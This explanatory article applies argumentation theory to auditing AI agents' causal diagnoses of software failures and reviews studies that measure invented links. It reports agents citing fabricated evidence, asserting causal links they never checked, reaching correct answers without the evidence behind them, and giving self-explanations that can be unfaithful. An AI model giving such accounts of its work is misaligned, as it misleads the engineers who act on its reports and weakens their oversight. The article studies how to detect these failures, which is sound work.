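# Auditing causal claims in AI agents' explanations with argumentation schemes and critical questions

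## Background on agent explanations, arguments and critical questions

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as database queries, code and searches, over many steps. Researchers have built agents that investigate failures in computer systems and produce a diagnosis, a statement of what caused the failure. Some diagnoses are obviously wrong, because the agent names a server that does not exist or an error that nobody logged. Others are harder to catch, because every component, event and measurement in them is real but the agent has made up the causal connection between them.

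An audit for that fault can use argumentation theory, the study of how people support and challenge claims in everyday reasoning. The auditor splits the diagnosis into parts, identifies the kind of argument each causal step relies on, asks the standard questions for that kind of argument, and checks the answers against evidence.

### What a diagnosis asserts

Much of the research on diagnostic agents concerns microservices, applications made up of many small programs that call one another over a network. A fault in one service can spread to others, so the service that raises the alarm is often not the one that broke. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 agent investigations of such faults. In each round of an investigation, the agent writes down a thought, takes an action such as querying telemetry (the logs, metrics and request traces that a system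 produces as it runs), and reads the result. A final prompt tells the agent to reason over what it has collected and report the service where the fault began and a graph of how the fault spread. Each arrow in that graph is a link, one asserted causal step from one thing or event to another. The agent can draw an arrow without first checking it with a query.

Links are also harder to get right than the things they connect. An agent can spot a troubled service from its telemetry alone, because its error rate or response time has jumped. To establish a link, the agent must also infer how the trouble spread from one service to the next, and bad readings from both services are not enough to show that. Lu and colleagues found a common error they call "edge untested", where the agent claims that a fault passed between two services without looking at the records of the calls between them.

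The following diagnosis is a constructed example, with no real incident behind it:

> "Checkout slowed at 14:05 because the 14:02 payment-service deployment leaked connections and exhausted the orders database's connection pool."

A deployment is the release of a new version of a program. A connection pool is a fixed set of open database connections that programs borrow for a query and then return. Code that borrows connections without returning them leaks them, and once none are left, later requests have to wait.

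In the example, the deployment, the full pool and the slowdown are all real. A reviewer who looks up the names, times and figures will find everything in order. But the same facts fit other histories. A rush of customers could have used up the pool, with the new release playing no part. The causation could even run backwards. Suppose an outside shipping-cost service becomes slow and holds up checkout. Each order then keeps its database connection for longer, and the pool fills as a result. The reviewer's lookups come out the same in all of these cases, because they never touch the words "because", "leaked" and "exhausted", which hold the causal content of the sentence. (The leak itself is not among the three facts. So far it is only something the agent has asserted.)

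This matters because engineers act on diagnoses. An engineer who believes this one will probably roll back the deployment, and if the cause lies elsewhere, the rollback wastes time while customers wait. An invented link is a connection between real things that the agent asserts without evidence for it. It may be false, or it may be true by luck. We don't yet know whether the checkout diagnosis contains an invented link, and we can't tell from the names and times alone.

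### Toulmin's six parts

In 1958 the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin published *The Uses of Argument*, which disputed that formal logic is the universal standard of good reasoning. Toulmin divided an argument into six parts, rather than the premises and conclusion of logic textbooks. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) goes through several of Toulmin's examples, the shortest of which is about the hair colour of a woman called Anne.

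| Part | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assertion that needs defending | Anne has red hair. |
| Data | The facts that the arguer offers for it | Anne is one of Jack's sisters. |
| Warrant | The general rule that lets those facts support the claim | Any sister of Jack's may be presumed a redhead. |
| Backing | The evidence that the warrant itself holds | All of Jack's sisters had red hair when people last looked. |
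| Qualifier | The strength of the step | Presumably |
| Rebuttal | The circumstances in which the step fails | Anne has dyed her hair, or it has gone white. |

The warrant is the part of an argument to check for invented links. Arguers often leave it unstated, and Toulmin drew it out by asking, "How do you get there?" *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses Toulmin's parts in a system where people and language models work on one argument as a shared diagram, and it notes that a reader can accept the evidence and still question the warrant. For example, an engineer reading the checkout diagnosis may accept that the deployment happened and the pool was full, but still want to know what rule leads from those facts to a leak.

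The backing a warrant needs depends on the subject. Toulmin's examples include the warrants that a whale will be a mammal, which taxonomy backs, and that a Bermudan will be a Briton, which nationality law backs. For a warrant such as "a deployment just before a pool fills up is probably what filled it", the backing would have to come from knowledge of how deployments and pools behave, such as past incidents or the code. More timestamps, even exact ones, would add data without backing the warrant.

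Verheij also reports that Toulmin distinguished facts that support a claim directly from facts that help only by ruling out an exception. This distinction is useful in an audit. The fact that Anne has not dyed her hair is no reason to presume it is red, but it rules out one exception to that presumption. Likewise, a finding that customer traffic was normal at 14:00 would rule out one alternative explanation to the leak, but it would not show that anything leaked.

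Applying this to a diagnosis is complicated because a diagnosis does not look like an argument. An argument gives reasons to believe its conclusion. The word "because" can introduce such reasons, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* notes, it can also introduce an explanation or a causal connection. In the checkout sentence it introduces a cause. Nobody needs persuading that checkout slowed, but the causal statement as a whole needs defending. So the auditor has to recast the sentence, with "the deployment caused the slowdown" as the claim and the telemetry facts as the data.

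### Arguments that stand until someone questions them

Everything said about Anne could be true and her hair could still be grey. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines it as reasoning whose premises give the conclusion real but tentative support that further information can defeat. Most diagnoses from telemetry, including good ones, are defeasible.

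The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton turned the idea into a method for evaluating arguments. His argumentation schemes are templates for common kinds of argument that support their conclusions only provisionally. Each scheme comes with a standard set of critical questions, each about one way in which an argument of that kind can fail. *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* (2002) traces this format to a 1963 doctoral thesis by Arthur Hastings, who wrote one premise of each scheme as a Toulmin warrant and attached a set of questions. Walton described twenty-five schemes in 1996, and a compendium he published with two colleagues in 2008 has ninety-six, including some for causal arguments.

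The 2002 paper illustrates the idea with two hikers, Helen and Bob. Bob sees some tracks and says a bear must have passed along the trail. His warrant is that tracks of this shape generally indicate a bear. If Helen accepts his premises, she should accept his conclusion for the time being. If she asks a critical question, such as whether another animal leaves similar tracks, the burden of proof moves back to Bob and his argument loses its force until he answers.

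Not every critical question shifts the burden of proof just by being asked. Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, separate questions that probe an assumption of the argument, which need no evidence, from questions that amount to an allegation against it, which need some. In the checkout case, anyone may ask whether the new release uses the orders database at all, since the diagnosis assumes that it does. Someone who suggests that a flash sale emptied the pool is making a new claim, and should have some evidence that there was a sale.

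Scholars have disagreed about how many critical questions an argument must answer to be good. On a strict reading, it needs adequate answers to all of them. On a looser reading, the questions are a checklist that reminds a critic where to look. Walton and Godden take a middle position, in which an argument must be able to answer the questions people actually ask, but nobody has to ask every question every time. Even good answers don't settle the matter permanently, because new information can reopen it and other considerations may count against the conclusion. A diagnosis that passes has therefore been checked only against a particular set of records and questions.

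One of their rules looks too lenient for AI agents. Once the arguer has replied, the questioner must show that the reply is inadequate, and they add that a satisfactory reply often needs no new information. This seems reasonable for people who have to get through a conversation, but a language model can easily produce a fluent reply to almost any question. If a reply alone restored the argument, an agent could defend an invented causal link with invented answers, so an audit has to require evidence that exists independently of the agent's reply.

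Critics can also aim at different places. The American philosopher John Pollock divided the considerations that defeat a defeasible argument into two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. An undercutting defeater attacks the connection between the reason and the conclusion. The example in Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, is an object that looks red under red lights. Knowing about the lights spoils the inference from "it looks red" to "it is red", but it gives no reason to think the object some other colour, since red things look red under red light too. (Toulmin's term "rebuttal" is broader and covers both kinds.)

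Evidence that the orders pool was already exhausted at 13:50 would rebut the checkout diagnosis, because a release at 14:02 cannot have caused something that happened before it. If the pool is instead exhausted around two o'clock every afternoon, whether or not there is a release, the timing would give little reason to blame the release, though the release might still be the cause on this particular day. An auditor who finds only an undercutting defeater like this can mark the causal link as unsupported, but doesn't have enough evidence to call it false.

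It may be possible to automate some of this work. Argument mining automatically extracts arguments, their parts and their relations from text. In a debate protocol, AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge who knows less or is less capable than they are.

### Explaining an event and explaining a decision

An engineer could ask the agent in the example "Why did checkout slow down?" or "Why did you blame the deployment?" The first question is about servers and databases, and logs, metrics and code can help answer it. The second is about what went on inside the model, which is much harder to inspect. The agent might answer the second question by saying that the deployment was the last change before the slowdown. That could be an accurate account of how the agent reached its diagnosis even if the diagnosis is wrong.

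It also helps to distinguish four properties of explanations. An explanation is plausible when it seems sensible to its audience. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines plausibility independently of correctness. The checkout diagnosis is plausible because a bad release that leaks connections is a believable story. An explanation is supported when there is evidence for each of its links, including backing for the warrants. It is true when things happened as it describes. The fourth property, faithfulness, applies to explanations of decisions and is the degree to which an agent's account of its own decision identifies what actually produced it. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) credits the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020).

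These properties can occur in almost any combination. A lucky guess is true but unsupported, while a well-supported diagnosis can be false if the real cause left no trace in the telemetry. An agent that admits it picked the most recent change as the cause may be giving a faithful account of an unsupported diagnosis. Another agent may cite a rising count of open connections when it was actually swayed by a colleague's hunch in the incident ticket. Its diagnosis could then be well supported even though its account of its own reasoning is unfaithful.

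Faithfulness is difficult to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to rely on indirect tests, whose results can vary with the task and the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the existing tests do not suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because one model can give different outputs, and different explanations, for the same input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports evidence that these explanations still carry some information. In its experiments, other models predicted a model's behaviour better when they could read its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions, although some explanations were highly misleading. Those experiments test how well an explanation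 predicts the behaviour of the model that wrote it, so an auditor who wants to know what filled the connection pool still needs evidence about the pool.

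## How often diagnoses name real things but get the connection wrong

To count wrong connections, researchers need failures whose true course they already know. They create these by fault injection, which means breaking one part of a working system on purpose and recording what happens. They give the agent the records without telling it which part they broke, then compare its diagnosis with what they did.

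Some of the resulting figures compare an agent's causal links with the true ones. Others show whether the agent looked at any evidence for its links. The two kinds of figure aren't interchangeable, because an agent can guess a link correctly without checking it, or check a link and misread the result.

### Scoring services and links separately

Lu and colleagues compare two graphs. One is the agent's, and the other shows the true propagation path, the chain of components through which a fault travels from its source to the visible symptom. The services are the nodes of each graph and the links are its edges. Two scores measure the overlap:

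> Node F1 = 2 × (services in both graphs) ÷ (services in the agent's graph + services in the true graph)
>
> Edge F1 = 2 × (links in both graphs) ÷ (links in the agent's graph + links in the true graph)

Both scores run from 0 to 1 and fall when the agent leaves out something true or adds something false. B→C and C→B count as different links.

Suppose a slow database (A) holds up an inventory service (B), which holds up checkout (C). The true path is A→B→C. An agent reports A→C→B, meaning that the database slowed checkout, which then slowed the inventory service. The agent has named all three services and no others, so Node F1 is 2 × 3 ÷ (3 + 3) = 1. But its links, A→C and C→B, match neither of the true links, A→B and B→C, so Edge F1 is 2 × 0 ÷ (2 + 2) = 0. The agent has also named the right root cause, so a benchmark that checks only the root cause would give it full marks.

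Lu and colleagues built the true causal graphs from 500 faults injected into TrainTicket, an open-source ticket-booking application that researchers use as a test system. They knew which service each fault had hit and when, so they traced its effects outward using telemetry from before and after the injection and a map of which services call which. An arrow required both a link between two services, either a call or a shared resource, and a sign of trouble in the telemetry. One annotator drew each graph with software help, two reviewers accepted or rejected it, and a senior author settled disagreements. The reviewers agreed on 97.4% of the graphs, but each accepted nearly all of them, so they would have agreed often even by chance. A real step that left no mark in the telemetry would get no arrow, and an agent that inferred it correctly would lose points.

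### Ten agents on the same 500 faults

Lu and colleagues ran nine agent frameworks, the programs that organise a model's investigation, on Qwen 3.5 Plus. They then reran one of them, ThinkDepth.ai, on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of these ten configurations investigated 500 faults, which gave 5,000 runs.

| Framework and model | Named the right service | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Edge F1 when the service was right |
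|---|---|---|---|---|
| mABC, Qwen | 42.6% | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| OpsAgent, Qwen | 45.8% | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| OpenRCA, Qwen | 46.6% | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| GoS, Qwen | 48.2% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| RCLAgent V2, Qwen | 53.4% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| TaskWeaver, Qwen | 65.2% | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| AIQ, Qwen | 77.6% | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen | 79.2% | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
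| Claude Code, Qwen | 79.6% | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Sonnet | 90.0% | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Agents score lower on the links between services (Edge F1) than on the services themselves (Node F1) in every row. The best configuration scores 0.79 for services and 0.64 for links, and the weakest scores 0.41 and 0.09. In runs that didn't name the right service, Node F1 is 16 to 43% lower than in runs that did, and Edge F1 is 43 to 69% lower. A failed agent often still finds many of the troubled services but can't put them in order.

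The last column matters most for an audit, because it leaves out every run that got the root cause wrong. Even there, no configuration averages more than 0.67. Replacing Qwen with Sonnet raised the share of right answers by 10.8 percentage points, but among the right answers Edge F1 went only from 0.66 to 0.67. Sonnet also kept finding the source when the fault was far from the alarm. Under Qwen, ThinkDepth.ai named the right service in 85.5% of cases where the fault had travelled two steps and 57.1% where it had travelled five, while under Sonnet the figure stayed between 85.7% and 96.8% at every distance. So the stronger model was much better at finding where a fault began and hardly better at saying how it spread. (Newer models have since replaced both.)

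An Edge F1 of 0.67 can come from missing links as well as invented ones, so it doesn't mean that a third of the links are invented. Suppose the true graph has four links. An agent that reports two of them and adds nothing false scores 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 4) = 0.67. An agent that reports all four and makes up four more scores 2 × 4 ÷ (8 + 4), which is also 0.67. An engineer would want to know whether a diagnosis is incomplete or half false, but can't tell from Edge F1 alone.

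Part of the gap between the two scores is also arithmetic. If the true path is A→B→C→D and the agent reports A→C→D, it has missed one service in four, and Node F1 is still 0.86. But it has missed both links that touch B and added a link, A→C, that isn't in the true graph, so Edge F1 falls to 0.4. Most engineers would call A→C a shortcut rather than an invention, since the trouble at A did reach C.

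Edge F1 also only compares the agent's links with the true ones, so a correct guess counts the same as a link the agent checked. To count invented links, someone has to read what the agent did.

### Links that the agent never checked

Lu and colleagues did this for the failures of one framework. They took all 154 ThinkDepth.ai runs that named the wrong service, 50 with Sonnet and 104 with Qwen, and compared the queries the agent made with the queries that would have confirmed or ruled out the fault. Two authors drew up a list of twelve failure codes and then applied it separately, assigning exactly the same codes to 144 of the 154 runs. A run can carry several codes. The ones that bear most directly on links are these:

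| Code | What went wrong | Sonnet | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge untested | The agent claimed that trouble passed between two services without examining the calls between them | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Semantics misread | It confused the calling and the called side in the records, which can reverse the direction of the fault | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Baseline gap | It never compared the readings with a healthy period before the incident | 26.0% | 51.9% |
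| Salience bias | It trusted the loudest anomaly without asking whether that was cause or symptom | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Timing gap | It never checked that the proposed cause came before the symptom | 4.0% | 8.7% |

These agents rarely failed to check that the cause came first, but in more than half of the failed runs they left at least one link untested (first and last rows). The leak in the checkout diagnosis fits that pattern.

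"Semantics misread" is a different fault, and it was the more common one with Sonnet. The agent retrieved evidence but mistook which service was the caller, so the resulting link is wrong. An auditor who asks only whether the agent checked the evidence will miss this error.

An untested link can still be true. The code records a missing check, and a service that calls a broken database probably is affected by it even if no one checks the calls. The 154 runs can't show how often that happens, because Lu and colleagues chose them for having the wrong answer. A second, more informative set covers 57 incidents in another demonstration system. Six frameworks investigated each incident on two models, making 684 runs with both right and wrong answers. Before Lu and colleagues added DiagGuard, their remedy for these failures, 57.3% of these runs contained an untested link.

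Some of those runs must have named the right service. Wrong runs averaged 3.29 different failure codes, right runs averaged 0.71, and all runs together averaged 1.94, so about 48% of runs were wrong. Even if every wrong run had an untested link, roughly 10% of all runs would have had one and still been right. The true number is probably higher. Every code was more common in wrong runs than in right ones, so a missing check is a warning sign but not proof of a wrong diagnosis.

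The rates also vary a lot between settings. "Semantics misread" appeared in 86.0% of Sonnet's failures on TrainTicket and in 11.8% of the 684 later runs. The difference is partly because the later set includes successes, but the systems, frameworks and one of the models also differed. None of these percentages can be taken as the rate at which AI agents in general skip or misread a link.

### Invented evidence and invented causes

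An agent can also make up evidence. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, distinguish this fault from unsupported causal claims. To test how language models reason about a failure when they don't have to find the evidence themselves, they gave the models a list of alerts that other software had produced and a map of the system showing which services call which and which machines host them. Six open-weight models of 3 to 104 billion parameters worked on 300 fault cases in two demonstration applications, under three workflows and with various forms of input, for a total of 48,000 runs. Each run had to produce three ranked hypotheses, each with a location, a type of fault, a propagation path and a justification.

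The researchers read samples of the output and listed sixteen reasoning failures. GPT-5 then labelled 3,073 runs as a judge model, a language model used to grade another model's output. Two of the researchers checked 30 of the labelled runs, and agreement was high.

Two of the sixteen failures are easy to confuse:

- Fabricated evidence means that the model cites an alert, metric, log or trace that isn't in its input. For example, it says disk activity on a database server went up when no such alert exists.
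- Spurious causal attribution means that the model claims one thing caused another without support from the alerts or the system map. In Riddell and colleagues' example, a model blames disk writes on one machine for delays in a shipping service, on the ground that the machine hosts the service. It doesn't.

A grader can find fabricated evidence by searching a list, and the instructions to GPT-5 called for up to three quick scans for each item a model cited. Spurious causation takes more work to find, because the grader has to identify the mechanism the diagnosis implies and decide whether the system could behave that way. A search for missing items would not catch the error in the shipping example.

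GPT-5 flagged spurious causal attribution more often than fabricated evidence, in 60 to 84% of runs compared with 44 to 52%, depending on the workflow. The rate of spurious attribution was 84% when models received everything at once and answered in a single pass, 73% when they could query the system map step by step, and 60% when they first wrote a plan and then carried it out. The rate for planned runs may be lower partly because two of the smaller models crashed or ran out of steps in most of them, and a run that never reaches a hypothesis makes fewer causal claims.

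These rates are rough, and the grading rules bias them in both directions. The judge stopped examining a hypothesis once it found fabricated evidence, so it would have missed any spurious causation in the same hypothesis. But one bad hypothesis out of three was enough to flag the whole run. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models often added a second and third explanation just because the task required three, so a rate of 84% doesn't mean that 84% of the models' leading explanations were faulty. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

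The definition is also narrower than that of an invented link. GPT-5 had instructions to accept plausible speculation that fitted the alerts and the map, so the checkout diagnosis might well pass if the payment service does use the orders database. A separate label, evidential insufficiency, covers claims whose evidence exists but is too weak, for instance because it fits other causes equally well or leaves the mechanism open. GPT-5 applied that label in 70 to 85% of runs, and it probably best describes the flaw in the checkout diagnosis.

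Riddell and colleagues then examined which failures were associated with wrong answers. The four that stood out were settling on one hypothesis too early, repeating the same steps without progress, picking evidence arbitrarily, and holding on to a belief after contrary evidence came in. When any of these occurred, correctness was at least 15 percentage points lower, and a right answer was at least 45% less likely. Spurious causal attribution wasn't among the four. Evidential insufficiency was associated with slightly more right answers, which the researchers attributed to their counting method, since a weak third hypothesis could count as a failure even when the first hypothesis was correct.

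That result suggests that checking whether the final answer is right may not catch invented links. In this data, the failures that best predict a wrong answer concern how the model searched, and a model can name the right service while explaining poorly how the problem spread.

Checking the path alone is also not enough, because a fault may not have taken a path that it could have taken. Riddell and colleagues counted a propagation path as valid if each step existed in the system map. In one of the two applications, Llama 3.3 with the planning workflow gave a valid path in its first hypothesis 72% of the time, but had the right location and fault type only 23% of the time.

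### Right answers without the path behind them

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents name the right root cause without establishing the path from it to the symptom. (The OpenRCA in the table above is an earlier agent.) Fang and colleagues injected 500 failures and marked each propagation path step by step, working forward from the known fault to its effects, which is safer than guessing backward from the symptoms. On average, eleven frontier models named at least one correct root-cause service in 76.0% of cases, and in 61.5% they also connected that service to the symptom by a verified path. Lu and colleagues cite these two numbers as shares of agents, but Fang and colleagues report them as shares of cases.

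The difference is 14.5 percentage points, so about one in five of the diagnoses with a correct service lacked a verified path. Fang and colleagues call these ungrounded diagnoses. The 76.0% figure is also a lenient measure, since some failures have more than one root cause and the models named exactly the right set in only 20.7% of cases.

Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) report a comparable figure for databases in *DataTrace*. They planted faults in data pipelines, the chains of tables and calculations that turn raw records into reports, and logged every item an agent opened while investigating. In their worked example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table of exchange rates is serving the previous day's values. Those rates feed the payments table, which feeds the revenue table, which feeds the dashboard. One agent inspects the rates and the payments,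 traces the connections and names the exchange-rate table as the cause. Another names the same table after reading the dashboard figure and a log.

Both agents are right, but Kwok and colleagues count the second as a lucky guess. They measure evidence recall, the fraction of items on the accepted evidence path that the agent opened. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores one third. A correct answer with a score below one half counts as unsupported. Seven proprietary models, each with 128 attempts, found the root cause 48% of the time on average, and on average 18% of a model's correct answers were unsupported. All seven gave some unsupported correct answers, though the share tended to be somewhat smaller for better models. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 68.8% of attempts, and 14.8% of its correct answers were unsupported. Grok 4.5 was right in 30.5% of attempts, and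 23.1% of its correct answers were unsupported.

All 75 unsupported answers came from tasks where the system had raised an explicit error. When a number was wrong but no error appeared, as in the exchange-rate example, all 105 correct diagnoses met the evidence threshold. This is probably because an error message can reveal the answer. In an earlier trial with renamed columns, the message revealed the offending column, and GPT-5 got every case right while opening on average 37% of the evidence path. The message is evidence of a kind, so calling these answers lucky guesses seems a little harsh. But the agent hadn't traced how the renamed column caused the failure, so if it described that route, it would be describing something it hadn't looked at.

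Evidence recall can mislead an auditor by giving an agent too much or too little credit. An agent gets credit for opening a table even if it ignores the contents, and it can pass the threshold with half of the path unopened. It can also lose credit for following a sound route other than the accepted one. Kwok and colleagues found that in 7 of their 64 tasks, an agent following a single shortest route could fall below the threshold.

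They also found that training changes the rate. On a separate batch of about 500 tasks, 16.3% of an open-weight Qwen model's correct answers were initially unsupported. Training it on example solutions raised that share to 52.1% and made it less accurate. Rewarding it for the evidence it inspected, as well as for correct answers, cut the share to 5.4% and raised its accuracy from 29.2% to 36.7%. So how often a model answers without inspecting the evidence depends at least partly on what developers reward.

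Agents that repair code can also reach a working fix through a poor process. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 runs in which an agent's fix passed the tests, and classed 10.7% as "lucky passes", in which the agent broke things and repaired them again, retried blindly, skipped verification or worked in a muddled order. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. The classification depends on a score that compares each run with other successful runs on the same task, so a different cut-off would give a different percentage. The classification also measures untidy work, and an untidy run may contain no false causal claim. For an audit of explanations, the result supports only the point that a working fix is weak evidence that the agent understood the fault.

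### Cloud software and planted faults

Nearly all of these figures come from cloud software, mostly from small demonstration systems. Lu and colleagues drew their 500 main cases from a benchmark introduced in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025), where RCA means root cause analysis. The benchmark's builders injected 9,152 faults of 25 types and kept 1,430 as validated failures. The studies are also not all independent. Seven of the eight people who wrote Lu and colleagues' study also worked on OpenRCA 2.0, so the similar gaps in the two studies are not independent confirmation. DataTrace and Riddell and colleagues' study come from other teams.

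Planted faults differ from natural ones. Riddell and colleagues used one fault at a time and note that real faults can overlap, which mixes up their alerts. Kwok and colleagues say that their synthetic faults don't occur as often as the same faults do in natural incidents. An agent might do better on ordinary outages, if most of those have simple causes, or much worse. To score it on those outages in the same way, someone would first have to establish what happened in each one.

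Links are also unusually easy to check in software. When one service calls another, the system can record the call, and an investigator can read the record months later. When an agent explains a patient's symptoms or a fall in sales, the connections it describes mostly leave no such record. We can't assume that the rates measured on microservices apply to those subjects. Invented links might be more common there and would certainly be harder to catch.

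## Splitting a diagnosis into claims, data and warrants

An agent can pack several links into one fluent sentence, and an auditor has to find them before checking them. So the audit begins by rewriting the diagnosis as a set of small arguments, one for each link:

1. List every causal expression. Verbs such as "exhausted" and "triggered" count as well as "because", and so do places where the agent only implies a cause.
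2. Write one argument per link, with a claim of the form "X caused Y".
3. Attach the data that the agent cited for that link, and nothing else.
4. Write the warrant as a general rule that could apply to other incidents.
5. Record any backing the agent gave for the rule.
6. Where the agent gave nothing, write "none".

Steps 4 and 6 can conflict because agents rarely state their warrants. If the agent stated no rule, the auditor should enter "none" in the warrant field. The auditor can then write the rule the argument would need in a separate field that marks it as the auditor's own.

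A search for causal words will miss some causal links. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), a proposed format for recording AI agents' reasoning, points out that arguments with unstated premises often lack words like "because" and "therefore". An agent might write, "The payment service went out at 14:02. By 14:05 checkout was slow." Neither sentence contains a causal word, but most readers will take the release as the cause. The search can also wrongly flag verbs such as "slowed" in "checkout slowed", which reports a change but not its cause.

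Step 3 is needed because an auditor who knows the system can often think of better evidence than the agent offered. Adding that evidence now would mean auditing the auditor's argument instead of the agent's, so it belongs in the later step of testing the link. Step 4 asks for a general rule because a rule about a single case only repeats the claim. An engineer can compare a general rule with past incidents, but nobody can check "if this release went out and this pool filled, then this release filled this pool" without already knowing what happened.

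### The checkout diagnosis as two arguments

The agent wrote that checkout slowed at 14:05 "because the 14:02 payment-service deployment leaked connections and exhausted the orders database's connection pool". The three causal expressions in this explanation describe two causal links, one from the deployment to the exhausted pool and one from the exhausted pool to the slow checkout.

| | Deployment → full pool | Full pool → slow checkout |
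|---|---|---|
| Claim | The deployment filled the pool. | The full pool slowed checkout. |
| Data cited for the two ends | A deployment went out at 14:02. The pool was full. | The pool was full. Checkout slowed at 14:05. |
| Data cited for the step | None | None |
| Warrant the agent stated | None | None |
| Backing the agent gave | None | None |
| Rule the argument needs (auditor's wording) | A release shortly before a pool fills is probably what filled it. | Requests that need a connection must wait when none is free. |
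| What could back that rule | Past incidents | The pool's documentation, or a test |

The agent cited data showing a release and a full connection pool, but none showing that the release led to the full pool. It gave no count of the connections held by the payment service and cited no change in the service's code.

The checkout link has a similar gap, because the agent cited no checkout request that waited for a connection. It is still better supported, because its rule follows from how connection pools work, which anyone can look up. Its main weakness is that the causation could run the other way, since slow checkouts can also fill a pool.

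There is a simple way to check whether a proposed rule fits the data. Bex and Prakken, in *Toulmin Argumentation Logic*, turn Toulmin's layout into a formal definition in which each warrant has a list of conditions and a consequent. The conditions must match the data and the consequent must match the claim. Two rules might connect the deployment to the full pool:

- *A release shortly before a pool fills is probably what filled it.* This needs a release and a pool that filled soon afterwards. The agent cited the release, but never said when the pool filled.
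- *Code that borrows connections without returning them will exhaust the pool.* This needs evidence that the new code fails to return connections, and the agent only asserted that.

The timing rule has weak backing and lacks a timestamp, while the leak rule has strong backing but depends on a fact nobody has established. I suspect diagnoses like this one are persuasive because readers switch between the two rules without noticing, and treat the evidence for the timing rule with the confidence they have in the leak rule.

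Backing can need its own argument, which Bex and Prakken's definition allows. One of Toulmin's examples is the rule that a Swede is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic, which rests on statistics about Swedes. A critic could accept the statistics and still ask whether the sample was biased. The same question applies to past incidents offered to support the timing rule, since engineers may be more likely to write up outages that a release caused.

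### How finely to split

Bex and Prakken also let the claim of one argument serve as data for another, so an auditor can divide a link into a chain. The deployment link divides at the leak into two arguments, first that the deployment caused a leak and second that the leak filled the pool. The second is fairly safe if the leak is large enough. Most of the doubt is in the first, for which the agent cited only the deployment itself. The finer split is better here because it shows an engineer where to look.

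But an auditor could go on dividing a diagnosis forever. A full pool makes requests queue, queued requests take longer, longer requests raise the average response time, and so on. Toulmin saw a similar problem with warrants. In a passage that Bex and Prakken quote, he says that argument could hardly begin if people demanded a justification for every warrant, so some have to be accepted provisionally.

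A reasonable policy is to divide a link when its parts need different evidence, and to stop when a single record or test could settle each part. The auditor should also divide only at things the agent mentioned. If the agent wrote "leaked", the leak gets its own step, but an auditor who adds that a retry loop failed to close its connections has invented a mechanism.

The choice of split affects any count of invented links. The same checkout diagnosis has two links under one split and three under another, so the share of unsupported links can change even though the diagnosis hasn't. Anyone comparing two agents needs to split both agents' diagnoses the same way.

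### Telling data from warrants

Critics have long objected that data and warrants are hard to tell apart. Toulmin asked "What have you got to go on?" to draw out the data (Hitchcock and Verheij, 2006) and "How do you get there?" to draw out the warrant. In practice, one sentence can answer both questions. For example, if an agent says that payment-service releases tend to leak connections, that could be a fact it is relying on or the rule it uses to infer the leak from the release.

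The philosopher James Freeman would treat warrants as part of the data, as Chang and Chang note. On his view, a general rule written into an argument is just another statement to reason from. David Hitchcock replies that such criticisms call for some revision of Toulmin's account, but that the warrant should remain a central concept for evaluating arguments. Elsewhere he concedes that there is generally more than one defensible answer to what an argument's warrant is.

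I think the objection matters less for an audit than for a theory of argument. Suppose one auditor treats "the release leaked connections" as data and another treats it as part of the warrant. Both will find that the diagnosis relies on an unsupported statement, the first because there is no record of the leak and the second because the warrant has no backing.

A general rule entered in the data field can be mistaken for something the agent observed. To prevent this, the auditor can require every item of data to cite a record the agent retrieved, and every warrant to apply beyond the present incident. A statement that meets neither requirement is another claim and needs its own argument.

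### Charitable repair

The main hazard is charitable repair, in which the auditor corrects the diagnosis while writing it out. People normally fill the gaps in an argument with whatever would make it work. This helps in conversation, but in an audit it hides the fault. The auditor, whether a person or a model, supplies a sensible warrant that the agent never had and then concludes that the agent's argument was sensible.

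Some language models were already good at supplying warrants in 2024. Gupta, Zuckerman and O'Connor (2024), in *Harnessing Toulmin's theory for zero-shot argument explication*, prompted models to break short arguments into Toulmin's parts. They then gave the model each reason and claim as two sentences joined by "therefore", and took the warrant from its answer. Two freelancers with graduate-level expertise in composition and rhetoric judged the warrants for 150 reason-claim pairs. They accepted 61.7% of GPT-4's warrants, 45.7% of those written by people, and 26.3% of those from Llama 2, a smaller open-weight model.

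The comparison with people is rough because the two judges often disagreed. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.18 for the human warrants and 0.24 for GPT-4's, where 1 is perfect. More importantly, they judged whether a warrant was relevant, explained the link, wasn't trivial, and had to hold for the claim to follow from the reason, not whether the argument's author had it in mind. GPT-4 wrote its warrants without seeing the rest of the author's text.

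So the 61.7% measures how well GPT-4 could complete someone else's argument. An auditor who asks a model to "find the warrant" in the checkout diagnosis will probably get a good one, even if the agent had none. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models probably write more convincing warrants, which would make charitable repair harder to notice.

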